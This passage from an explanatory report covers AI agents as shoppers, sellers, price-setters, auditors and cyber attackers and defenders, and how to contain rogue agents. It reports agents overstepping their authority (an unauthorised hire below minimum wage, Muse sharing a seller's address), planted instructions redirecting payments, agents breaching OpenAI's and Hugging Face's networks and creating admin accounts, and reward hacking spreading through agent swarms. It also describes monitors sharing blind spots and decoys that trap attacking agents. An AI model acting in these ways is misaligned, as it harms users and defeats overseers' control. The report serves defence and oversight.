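Agents made worse purchases when they had more search results to choose from. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found and accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't harm a customer, but once sellers notice the habit,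 they have more reason to reply quickly than to offer a better meal.

Some of the simulated businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and planted instructions often led them to send every payment to the manipulator.

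Companies have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may wait longer to compare offers. Whatever model the customer uses, a marketplace could already remove the advantage of speed by holding back all offers for a minute and delivering them together.

### When one side has the better agent

In December 2025, Anthropic let its Claude models trade real belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, then bargained for them with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without anyone approving them, and the employees then brought in the items and swapped them. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had, but the employees were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such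 a service.

Alongside that real market, Anthropic ran three others purely for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, while the median price was only $12. Someone who bought ten items and sold ten through Haiku would have ended up about $51 worse off than with Opus. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

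People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference, so firm instructions did not measurably make up for a weak model.

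This was a small trial among volunteer colleagues, with no companies trying to exploit anyone. It still exposes a gap in the usual consumer protections, most of which start with a complaint. A person who overpays by $2.45 and thinks the price was fair won't complain, and no seller has done anything wrong. An independent body could instead run the same purchases through different agents and publish what each one paid.

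### An AI shopkeeper with an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gave an agent a small shop to run in the company's office. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs used newer models and better tools, and weeks with a loss became rare.

They also put a second AI agent in charge of the first, to set targets and limit how much it gave away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its manager, which ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind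 spots.

The researchers got better results by telling the AI shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic.

People still had to protect the business from the agents' mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The shopkeeper agent also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It could not pay suppliers itself, so a person saw each purchase before it went through.

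### Mandates, caps and approvals

Few people want an agent that can't pay for anything, so companies have built ways to let agents pay within limits. One is the mandate, a signed record of what the buyer has allowed, similar to the delegation token that the bakery's owner gave her agent to buy flour. Google's payment protocol for agents uses mandates. Bansal and colleagues note that more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped to develop the protocol.

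The owner could sign a mandate for a specific mixer after seeing it, or sign one in advance for any mixer that costs under £1,500 and has a 20-litre bowl. Signing in advance saves her time, but it doesn't close any gaps in her wording, such as her failure to mention service contracts.

A spending cap limits the loss when the wording of an agent's instructions fails to prevent a bad purchase. It needs to cover a period as well as a single purchase, because an agent with a £50 limit on each purchase can still spend £2,000 in 40 purchases. A cap doesn't detect unsuitable purchases within the limit, such as a mixer that is too small for the owner's needs.

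A customer who shops through an AI agent still has to look at what she is buying. When Muse, Meta's AI agent, shops through the payment company Stripe, it asks her to approve the total in the chat. With some sellers it then pays with a single-use card that works only for the approved purchase, so it can't add a service contract afterwards. Meta also uses a separate program, Sentinel, to supervise Muse. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet and decides when to ask the customer.

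These arrangements depend on customers knowing what they have agreed to. In September, Muse negotiated the sale of an item that a user, Matt Robb, had listed on Facebook Marketplace. It agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, but he didn't realise that anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that it was unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions or used ones he had already given it. If he had given them, the approval step worked as designed but didn't protect him.

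People also approve things without reading them. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor who received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. His agent had added four cartons to a basket of groceries, and he had checked out the basket himself. This is one anecdote, and there is little direct evidence of how often shoppers do the same. Bernardi and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the wider tendency to defer too readily to a machine's judgement.

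The egg example suggests that the usual approval screen shows the wrong information. A grocery total a few dollars too high looks normal, but the investor would have been more likely to notice a note that eggs were not on his list. An agent could show its customer only what differs from the request, such as an item nobody mentioned, an unfamiliar seller, or a contract that renews automatically. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should compare the basket with the list, because an agent that added eggs by mistake may also fail to report them.

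Muse purchases through Stripe's checkout come with some protection, including free returns, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout*. Free returns can remedy mistakes such as buying a mixer that is too small, but they don't help when a stranger has obtained a seller's address.

### High prices without a conspiracy

Some harms remain even when every agent does what its principal wants. Suppose two mills supply the local bakeries, which buy 100 sacks of flour a week from whichever mill is cheaper. Each sack costs £8 to produce. If both mills charge £10, each sells 50 sacks and makes £100 profit a week. If both charge £14, each makes £300.

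A mill that cuts its price to £13 takes all the orders and makes £500 that week. But if the other mill responds by going down to £10 and staying there, both are back to £100 a week. Let d be how much a pound of profit next week counts compared with a pound this week. Keeping the price at £14 is then at least as profitable as undercutting when:

300 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 500 + 100d ÷ (1 − d)

This is true whenever d is 0.5 or more. Nearly every business values next week's money at more than half of this week's, so two mills that each expect the other to retaliate can both stay at £14 without exchanging a message. The bakeries then pay £400 a week more than they would at £10.

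In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that such programs were of limited practical concern because they often needed long training and competitors might exploit them. A language model needs no special training for each market, and a shopkeeper can give it instructions in plain English.

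Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few competing firms. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, and the agents' efforts to avoid a price war seem to have been part of the reason. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents representing firms that sold several products decided how much of each to supply, and they divided the market between them.

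These simulations show that agents can keep prices high, but not how often they do so in real markets, which have more sellers and where high prices attract new ones. The legal problem is clearer. Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and a mill does not enter into one by telling its agent to maximise profit.

Before a large firm uses a pricing agent, regulators could test it in a simulated market against copies of itself and ask the firm to change any instructions that lead to high prices. They would need to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed. Buyers' agents could also help by looking for new suppliers every week, which a busy baker is unlikely to have time to do. However, the agents in Bansal and colleagues' market contacted too few businesses to be much use for this.

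### When many agents sell at once

Agents can also do harm by reacting alike. Suppose ten funds own the same bond, and each time a fund sells its holding, the price drops by one percentage point. One fund's agent sells when the price has fallen by 3%, the next at 6%, another at 9%, and so on. Bad news that lowers the price by 3% causes only one sale, and the price ends up 4% down. If all ten agents sell at 3%, the same news takes the price down by 13%.

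Each fund's rule may be sensible, and its manager can't see the danger by examining that rule alone. A similar problem arose in 1987, before there were AI agents, when many US investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell. Their selling probably worsened that October's crash, in which the main US share index lost more than a fifth of its value in one day.

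AI agents could be more alike than those investors were, because many firms may build theirs on the same few models. Even models from different companies can share a habit, and every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first offer. But trading agents wouldn't necessarily all sell at once, because each fund can give its agent its own data, instructions and risk limits. Some agents might buy when people are selling in fear.

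A stock exchange can protect investors by pausing trading when prices fall too fast, even without knowing why everyone is selling. Exchanges have done this since the 1987 crash. A pause gives people time to find out what has happened, and it is easier than cancelling the trades afterwards. Financial regulators could also ask large funds which models their agents use, and run all the agents through the same simulated crisis to see how many sell.

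### Decisions that nobody can oversee

Bernardi and colleagues consider how institutions could gradually hand over their important decisions to AI until people can no longer supervise those decisions. This harm would be slower and less obvious than a market crash.

Each step in handing decisions to AI can look like good management. Suppose a bank decides on 100,000 loan applications a year, and each decision costs £30 with human staff or £1 with AI, so switching saves £2.9 million. If the AI system's mistakes cost £1 million more than the staff's did, the bank is still £1.9 million better off. This calculation leaves out the knowledge the bank loses when its loan officers move to other jobs. If every other bank also switches, there may soon be nobody left to hire who can tell whether the AI's loan decisions are sound.

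In Bernardi and colleagues' example, the initial harm occurs when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The later impact could be that the AI occasionally makes much worse decisions than a person would, even if it decides better on average. In the extreme, if AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, people could permanently lose control of society.

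To avoid this, they propose that governments restrict automation in some industries and public offices until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as drug companies must run trials before selling a drug. A trial can measure average quality fairly quickly, but rare disasters take much longer to rule out. If a system makes 3,000 decisions without a disaster, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its rate of disasters is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 decisions without a disaster, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

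One defence is to require human approval for certain decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. Institutions could also audit important decisions before acting on them, and test the auditors by planting bad decisions for them to find. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help staff report what the audits miss.

Government agencies could remove a harmful AI system from a position of power, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. This is the least developed of the proposals. An agency that removes the system deciding a bank's loans has to replace it quickly, when the bank no longer has loan officers to do the work.

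### Can AI check AI?

Bernardi and colleagues expect institutions to come to rely on AI auditors as AI systems' work gets harder for people to follow. An auditor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

Suppose a bank's AI system gets 200 of 10,000 loan decisions wrong, and an auditor catches 80% of the errors, leaving 40. Now suppose the auditor runs on the same model as the bank's system and can't detect half of the errors, for the same reason that the system made them. It misses those 100 and catches 80% of the rest, so 120 remain. A second auditor built on that model would reduce the number only to 104. The shop manager that approved so many of its shopkeeper's requests is a small example of this problem.

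An auditor from another developer should do better, though Bansal and colleagues' results show that different models can share a weakness. People are also useful even when they can't check everything. If a loan officer re-examined 500 randomly chosen decisions after the first audit, she would expect to find about six of the remaining errors, enough to show that the auditor was missing some. She would have to work from the original documents, because she might miss errors that an AI system's summary left out.

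Results provide another check. A bank can see whether a borrower repays, regardless of how any model rated the application. But results take time, and they reveal less about the applicants the bank turned down, who might have repaid. Waiting for results does not work as a check on a decision such as whether to escalate a military conflict.

### Would competition and law keep people in charge?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this process could go much further than badly supervised banks. Governments and companies have had to consider people's interests partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, even if no law changes. The effects can reinforce one another, since people who earn less have less political influence, and a government that depends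 less on their taxes has less reason to protect their incomes.

The paper concludes that such a gradual loss of influence could end in an existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile AI system. The argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, but part of it has a precedent in political scientists' long-standing argument that governments funded by oil revenue answer less to their citizens than those that depend on taxing them.

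Sceptics can reply that competition and law keep people in charge. If a bank's AI system lends badly, the bank loses money, and customers it treats unfairly can go elsewhere. An AI system can't own the bank, vote or sit on a board. Owners, voters and directors can take away its authority whenever they like, and they have strong reason to if it stops serving them.

This answer is good when the person who chose the AI system suffers from its mistakes and can see them. The bakery's owner will replace an agent that keeps buying the wrong mixers. The answer is weaker when the harm falls on others, because competition rewards the bank that cuts its staff, and the two mills make more money when their agents keep prices high. Legal authority is also of limited use to a director who can dismiss an AI system but can't tell when she should. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also applies to the law, since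 the governments that write and enforce it would be under the same pressure to automate.

Another criticism, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has not stopped so far, but institutions often take years to adopt new technology, and a slow handover would give them more chances to notice what they were losing.

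*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single cause and no single decisive event. There would be no agent to switch off or operator to sue, so much of the response has to come after the technology is developed, in how society adopts AI and makes sure that people who lose their jobs can still afford what they need.

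Institutions can at least test whether they could still take back control. Hospitals practise for power cuts, and a bank could practise by having its staff decide on loans without AI for a week. If they can't do it, the bank's legal right to stop using the system is of little use, and it should hire and train people before it needs them.

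## Can defensive AI agents detect and stop harmful ones?

On 30 November 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers were using AI agents to automate break-ins. It had already responded to numerous cases in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), covers tools such as ARTEX and Cairn, in which a language model runs stages of the attack. CISA found that attackers using these tools rely on the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but they work faster, try more ways in and target more organisations.

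Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached a similar view a few days earlier. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and none involved new weaknesses.

Some familiar defences work at any speed. If the flour mill takes an old server off the internet, neither a slow attacker nor a fast one can reach it. Other defences depend on somebody noticing an intruder and responding in time, and these can fail against a faster attacker that uses the same methods.

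Small organisations also lose some of the protection they had from being of little interest to attackers. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). Agents are cheap enough to run against small targets too, such as a bakery's forgotten web pages. Roth recommends removing anything an attacker can reach that people don't need for their jobs.

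### When the response takes longer than the attack

A response prevents the damage only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the attacker needs

Suppose an intruder gets into one of the mill's servers to copy its customer records. A person would need ten hours to find and copy them, while an agent would need 20 minutes.

| Time after the break-in | The mill | Human intruder | AI agent |
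|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Software raises an alert | Looks around the server | Looks around the server |
| 15 minutes | An analyst opens the alert | Still looking around | Has found the records |
| 20 minutes | The analyst is investigating | Still looking around | Has copied the records |
| 60 minutes | A manager agrees to disconnect the server | Has found a useful password | Has gone |
| 65 minutes | The server is offline | Has lost access, with no records | Has gone |

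The mill stops the human intruder with almost nine hours to spare but is 45 minutes too late to stop the agent. CISA recommends better detection of automated intrusions, which a company that takes a day to notice one needs. But instant detection would save the mill only one minute, because most of its delay comes from the analyst and the manager. The mill therefore also has to decide in advance what to disconnect and who may do it. CISA advises organisations to name people who can carry out containment measures approved and tested in advance.

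The mill's figures are invented, but security companies report attacks on a similar scale. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, in which an intruder's agents helped breach a company's network in under ten hours, work that would normally take weeks. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google's researchers found agents that took over a cloud resource and then planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. In an interview covered in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said some complete intrusions took only minutes. All three companies sell protection against such attacks and chose which cases to publish, so these times are better evidence of what is possible than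 of what is typical.

Defenders can be far slower than attackers. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) reports that a new detection rule takes weeks to go live in the British government, while attackers rebuild their malicious software as fast as anyone detects it.

Speed makes agents easier to notice. Attackers who use them currently give up stealth, and CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity and for security software that has been switched off. An attacker could tell the agents to slow down, but defenders would then regain some of the time they lose to faster attacks.

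### How Hugging Face used AI against the intruders

Hugging Face's response to OpenAI's agents in July is an unusually well-documented case of AI on both sides. Hugging Face's systems produce far more security records than its staff could read, so it uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from the daily noise. The alarm came from connecting several of these signs.

Staff then used analysis agents to find out what the intruders had done, giving them a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. No team did the same work by hand for comparison, but the time saving is plausible. It matters because intruders can keep using a stolen credential until someone realizes it needs replacing.

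The case is weaker evidence that AI can stop an attack in progress. The intruders had copied private code before Hugging Face locked them out, and most of their activity had already ended for other reasons. The alarm may also have taken too long to reach a person. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerting system so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day.

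The log also had limits as evidence. The agents came from OpenAI's test, and no human attacker was waiting to take over. Yet on 20 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed the company had caught the attack before the humans who started it became involved.

### When the model refuses to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. Hugging Face then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

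David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, took the episode as proof that the US should stop limiting its models on tasks that Chinese models will perform. Delangue made a related case for open models, arguing that attackers' agents ignore such limits anyway. Forlini (2026) reports both views in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* and notes that Delangue's business is built on open models. Sacks and Delangue's complaint about the safeguards is fair, but removing the safeguards for everyone would also help attackers. Hugging Face itself said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

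A provider can't always tell a defender from an attacker by reading the request, because both may submit the same malicious code. Under vetted access, a security team proves its identity and purpose in advance and gets a model with fewer restrictions. In Anthropic's November 2026 release, for example, general customers get Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of the same underlying model.

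Vetting also has drawbacks. A company that applies on the morning of an attack may not get an answer until the attack is over, and a thief who steals a vetted account gets the less restricted model. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns that governments could become dependent on a few AI companies in the longer term, because defenders will need the best tools to keep up and those companies are likely to provide them.

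Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready to run on one's own machines before an incident. This suits companies with their own servers and engineers, but a small business such as a bakery would have to rely on a security firm that had made the same preparations. A government ban on open-source models could also rule out this option. The Trump administration was considering one in July, when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

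### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can also use agents to find and repair software flaws before an attack. This is probably the most advanced defensive use of AI, partly because an agent can check its own work. If a specially made file crashes a program before the repair but not afterwards, the agent has good evidence that the repair works.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested the idea in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. They found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws.

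Google DeepMind reported two months later that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects in half a year, and that people had reviewed each one before submission. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies its Mythos model to search for flaws in their own software and in other widely used software. CPO Magazine reports that private tests of such models have uncovered scores of unknown flaws, some of them a decade or two old.

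A known flaw remains dangerous until every user installs the repair. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes old flaws, according to The Record. Attackers can also use each repair to work out where the flaw was, so faster discovery may put organisations that are slow to update at greater risk for a while.

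Suppose the mill's software has 100 flaws, and the mill's agent finds and repairs 90. An attacker's agent that finds half of all flaws, regardless of which ones the mill's agent found, would still find about five of the remaining ten, and one may be enough for an attack. An attacker using the same model as the mill will probably find fewer, because the remaining flaws are the kind that model tends to miss. Defenders therefore gain a lot from using a new model before attackers can, which is a strong argument for giving software makers early access.

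Britain plans to combine this work with live defence in a national system called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks in real time, with each organisation controlling its own. The plan requires AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems, and the NCSC doesn't yet have it.

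### Watching agents and wasting their time

When an agent misbehaves, its operator has an advantage over an outside defender because the operator can read the agent's instructions and often its written reasoning. After the July attack, OpenAI decided to monitor its research agents' reasoning more widely. But the UK AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An operator should therefore also watch what its agents do, such as which computers they contact.

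Outsiders usually see only an agent's actions, but those can be informative. Elastic, a security company, compared the Hugging Face break-in with its detection rules and concluded that the attack followed familiar steps that the rules already cover. Elastic made the comparison afterward, so it doesn't show that a busy security team would have picked out the relevant alerts at the time.

Decoys can waste an attacker's resources as well as reveal the attacker. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a decoy that uses planted text to lead an attacking agent into an endless series of folders. The agent's owner pays for the computing it uses to open each folder, while the defender creates the next one at almost no cost. The defences in the paper worked in more than 95% of the researchers' trials. Since 2025, Cloudflare has offered a milder version that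 leads crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages if they ignore a website's rules on crawling.

At the mill, a trap that held the agent for 50 minutes would have kept it from finishing its copy of the records, because with the delay it would have needed 70 minutes and the server went offline after 65. But the researchers tested models from 2024, and newer ones are better at ignoring planted text. Trapping one agent also does little about the rest of a group, and at Hugging Face about 700 agents were sharing what they learned.

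### When the defender does the damage

Defensive agents can cause harm of their own. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon argues that this prevents defenders from using AI as freely as attackers do. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and little is lost when it fails, whereas a defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked and tries it on the live systems it is supposed to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's further point that a company's board may see little difference between an attack that takes down the computers and a botched defence that does the same.

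In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. No AI agent was involved, but a defensive agent with permission to change many computers at once could make a similar mistake.

Whether to let software act on an alarm depends on how often alarms are right and on what a mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is right, D the damage that acting immediately would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting without waiting for a person is worthwhile when:

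p × D > (1 − p) × C

Suppose acting at once would save the mill £50,000 in a real attack, and one alarm in 100 is correct, as with the detector in the earlier example. Acting on every alarm would then save an average of £500 per alarm. Signing an employee out costs about £10 in lost time when the alarm is false, an average of £9.90 per alarm, so the mill should let software do it. Shutting down the ordering system costs £20,000 when the alarm is false, an average of £19,800 per alarm, so a person should check first. An automatic shutdown would be worthwhile only if at least about 29% of alarms were correct.

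This calculation leaves out an attacker who sets off alarms on purpose. If the mill's software signs people out whenever it detects a suspicious login, someone could fake suspicious logins for the entire staff and shut down the mill without breaking in.

Automated systems can also provoke each other. Say the bakery's agent repeatedly tries to place an order on the mill's slow website, and the mill's defensive agent blocks it. The bakery's agent tries again through another connection, which looks like evasion, so the mill's agent blocks the whole cloud service behind that connection. Forty other bakeries that use the service can no longer order flour, although neither agent was hostile.

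Much simpler programs have escalated in this way. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set each one's price for a biology textbook based on the other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other 1.27059 times, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The biologist Michael Eisen's lab came across the book when new copies cost about $2 million, and he watched the price rise to a peak of $23.7 million. A price limit would have stopped this early. A defensive agent likewise needs a limit on how many accounts or connections it can block before a person has to review what it is doing.

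### Can the defenders be trusted?

A defensive agent needs wide access to be useful. It may read everyone's logs, handle passwords and disconnect machines, which would make it a valuable target for hijacking. Attackers write some of the text it reads and could hide instructions in a file name or a log entry. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance has issued guidance on the risks of AI agents, including overly broad access, unpredictable behaviour and actions that happen faster than people can review them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. These risks also apply to defensive agents.

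A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may also miss the same things, as with the bank's AI auditors. OpenAI's investigators had this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack it had taken part in.

Another possible weakness of agent teams is that cheating can spread among their members. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, and agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

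These weren't security teams, but the same behavior would be worrying in one. A defensive agent could cheat by closing alerts without investigating them, which would make its performance figures look excellent. Suppose two agents are each assigned to check every alert, and each skips 2% of its checks. If they skip independently, both skip the same alert 0.04% of the time. If the second agent instead copies 94% of the skips it sees the first get away with, both skip almost 1.9% of alerts, about 47 times as many.

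As a precaution, a company can give a checking agent only the original evidence, without showing it how the first agent did its work. The drawback is that agents investigating an attack may need to share what they find. The company can also plant a few fake intrusions each week to see whether the agents report them.

### Striking back

If a defender's agent traces an attack, breaking into the attacker's computer to shut it down would probably be a crime in the US. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no general exception for victims, and neither does Britain's computer misuse law. Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let victims enter an attacker's computer in some circumstances, for example to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack, but neither passed.

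The ban also makes practical sense because the apparent source of an attack may be another victim. OpenAI's agents relayed some of their traffic through someone else's account, so if Hugging Face had struck back at the apparent source, it could have damaged that victim's systems. An automated counterattack would make the same mistake faster, and the victim's own defensive agent might treat it as a new attack.

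Traps make the boundary harder to draw. A trap made of endless folders stays on the defender's own computers and only wastes the attacker's time, so the attacker has little ground for complaint. But Pasquini and colleagues also tested a version in which planted text leads the attacking agent to compromise the machine it runs on. A court might see this as unauthorised access, even though the defender never enters that machine directly. A cautious company would use only traps that waste time, and would pass what it learned about the attacker to the police and the company hosting the attacking computer.

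### Which actions need a person?

The NCSC suggests judging a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. It recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. Applying the NCSC's criteria to the measures above suggests roughly the following division of work.

| Action | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
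| Sorting alerts and reconstructing events | Agent, with a person checking samples | Changes nothing on live systems |
| Signing out one account or blocking one connection | Agent, up to a fixed number an hour | Affects few people and is easy to undo |
| Delaying a suspected intruder in a decoy | Agent | Honest users have little reason to be there |
| Disconnecting a system that others depend on | A named person, following a tested plan | A false alarm stops useful work |
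| Repairing software on a live system | A person, after an agent has written and tested the repair | A bad repair can cause an outage |
| Entering someone else's computer | Not the defender | Probably illegal, and it may harm another victim |

Hugging Face's success fits this division because its agents mostly read records and left the rebuilding to staff. Chismon's warning that agents aren't yet ready to defend systems on their own fits it too. The hardest case is disconnecting an important system, because the attack may be over before a person can approve the disconnection, but an agent that acts without approval may cause an outage.

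Preparation can shorten that wait. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI's new Countershift programme tells organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to act. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes an employee at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water. The utility could find out beforehand by testing each disconnection at a quiet time. It could then let software disconnect the office computers automatically, but leave decisions about the pumps to a person. Many small utilities have nobody on duty overnight, so Thomas wants the government to pay for shared round-the-clock monitoring.

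## How can a rogue agent be contained?

Containing an agent means stopping it from acting further, spreading or regaining access. The difficulty depends mostly on who controls the computers it runs on and the systems it has reached. Whether the agent has its own aim or is pursuing its owner's aim by forbidden means matters much less, because both kinds need a computer to run on.

| Situation | Example at the bakery | Who can stop it |
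|---|---|---|
| The operator controls every machine involved | The bookkeeping agent, running on the office computer, starts deleting invoices | The owner |
| The agent runs on the operator's machines but acts through other people's systems | It has opened accounts with three suppliers and placed weekly orders | The owner can stop the agent, but the suppliers have to cancel the orders |
| Copies run where no operator will cooperate | A copy runs on servers that it rented under a false name | Nobody directly, though companies can withdraw the services it needs |

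An agent can move from its developer's network to another company's servers. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own network and then ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The models still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them without asking anyone once it knew the agents were its own.

### Why closing the program is not enough

If the bakery's owner closes her agent's program, the agent stops making decisions, but the things it has already set up may keep running.

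| What remains | What could happen next | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled task on the office computer | It starts the agent again at 6 a.m. | The owner |
| A bank password saved in an online file | A thief or another agent finds it and makes payments | The bank, by replacing the password |
| A weekly order with the mill | Forty sacks of flour arrive on Monday | The mill |
| The agent's notes | A new agent reads them and resumes the old plan | The owner |

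It is safer to disconnect the office computer before changing the passwords, and to change them from another computer. If she changes the bank password while the agent can still read her email, the agent may receive the new one.

Responders can clean up only what they know about. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to security incidents, recommends listing every identity an AI system can use before an incident happens. The list would include the system's keys, its service accounts, the tokens that let it act for someone else and the other programs that trust it. Saul also advises working out in advance which parts of a system an organisation can isolate without stopping its business, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The list of identities can become long. OpenAI's clean-up, for example, included removing administrator accounts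 that its agents had created.

### What operators can do before an agent gets out

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten practices. The first seven cover preparation, detection, response and recovery. The practices are mainly for AI developers and testers, but NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses advanced AI to adopt them.

Practice 1 covers technical controls. An agent should have only the access its task requires, and agents should communicate with each other only through intended channels. Where possible, operators should discard infrastructure after one use, so that nothing an agent leaves behind survives into the next task. They should also look for any way an agent could run a model unmonitored.

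The agencies recommend limiting an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses, if possible, and sending its traffic through a monitored gateway. The list would let the bakery's agent reach only the bank and three suppliers. The owner wouldn't have to guess which cloud company the agent might try to rent from, but the agent also couldn't look for a cheaper mill.

Operators should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in these controls. The agencies therefore advise having both people and AI systems test the controls before relying on them, but using AI testers only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. This restriction is sensible because the July incidents began as hacking tests.

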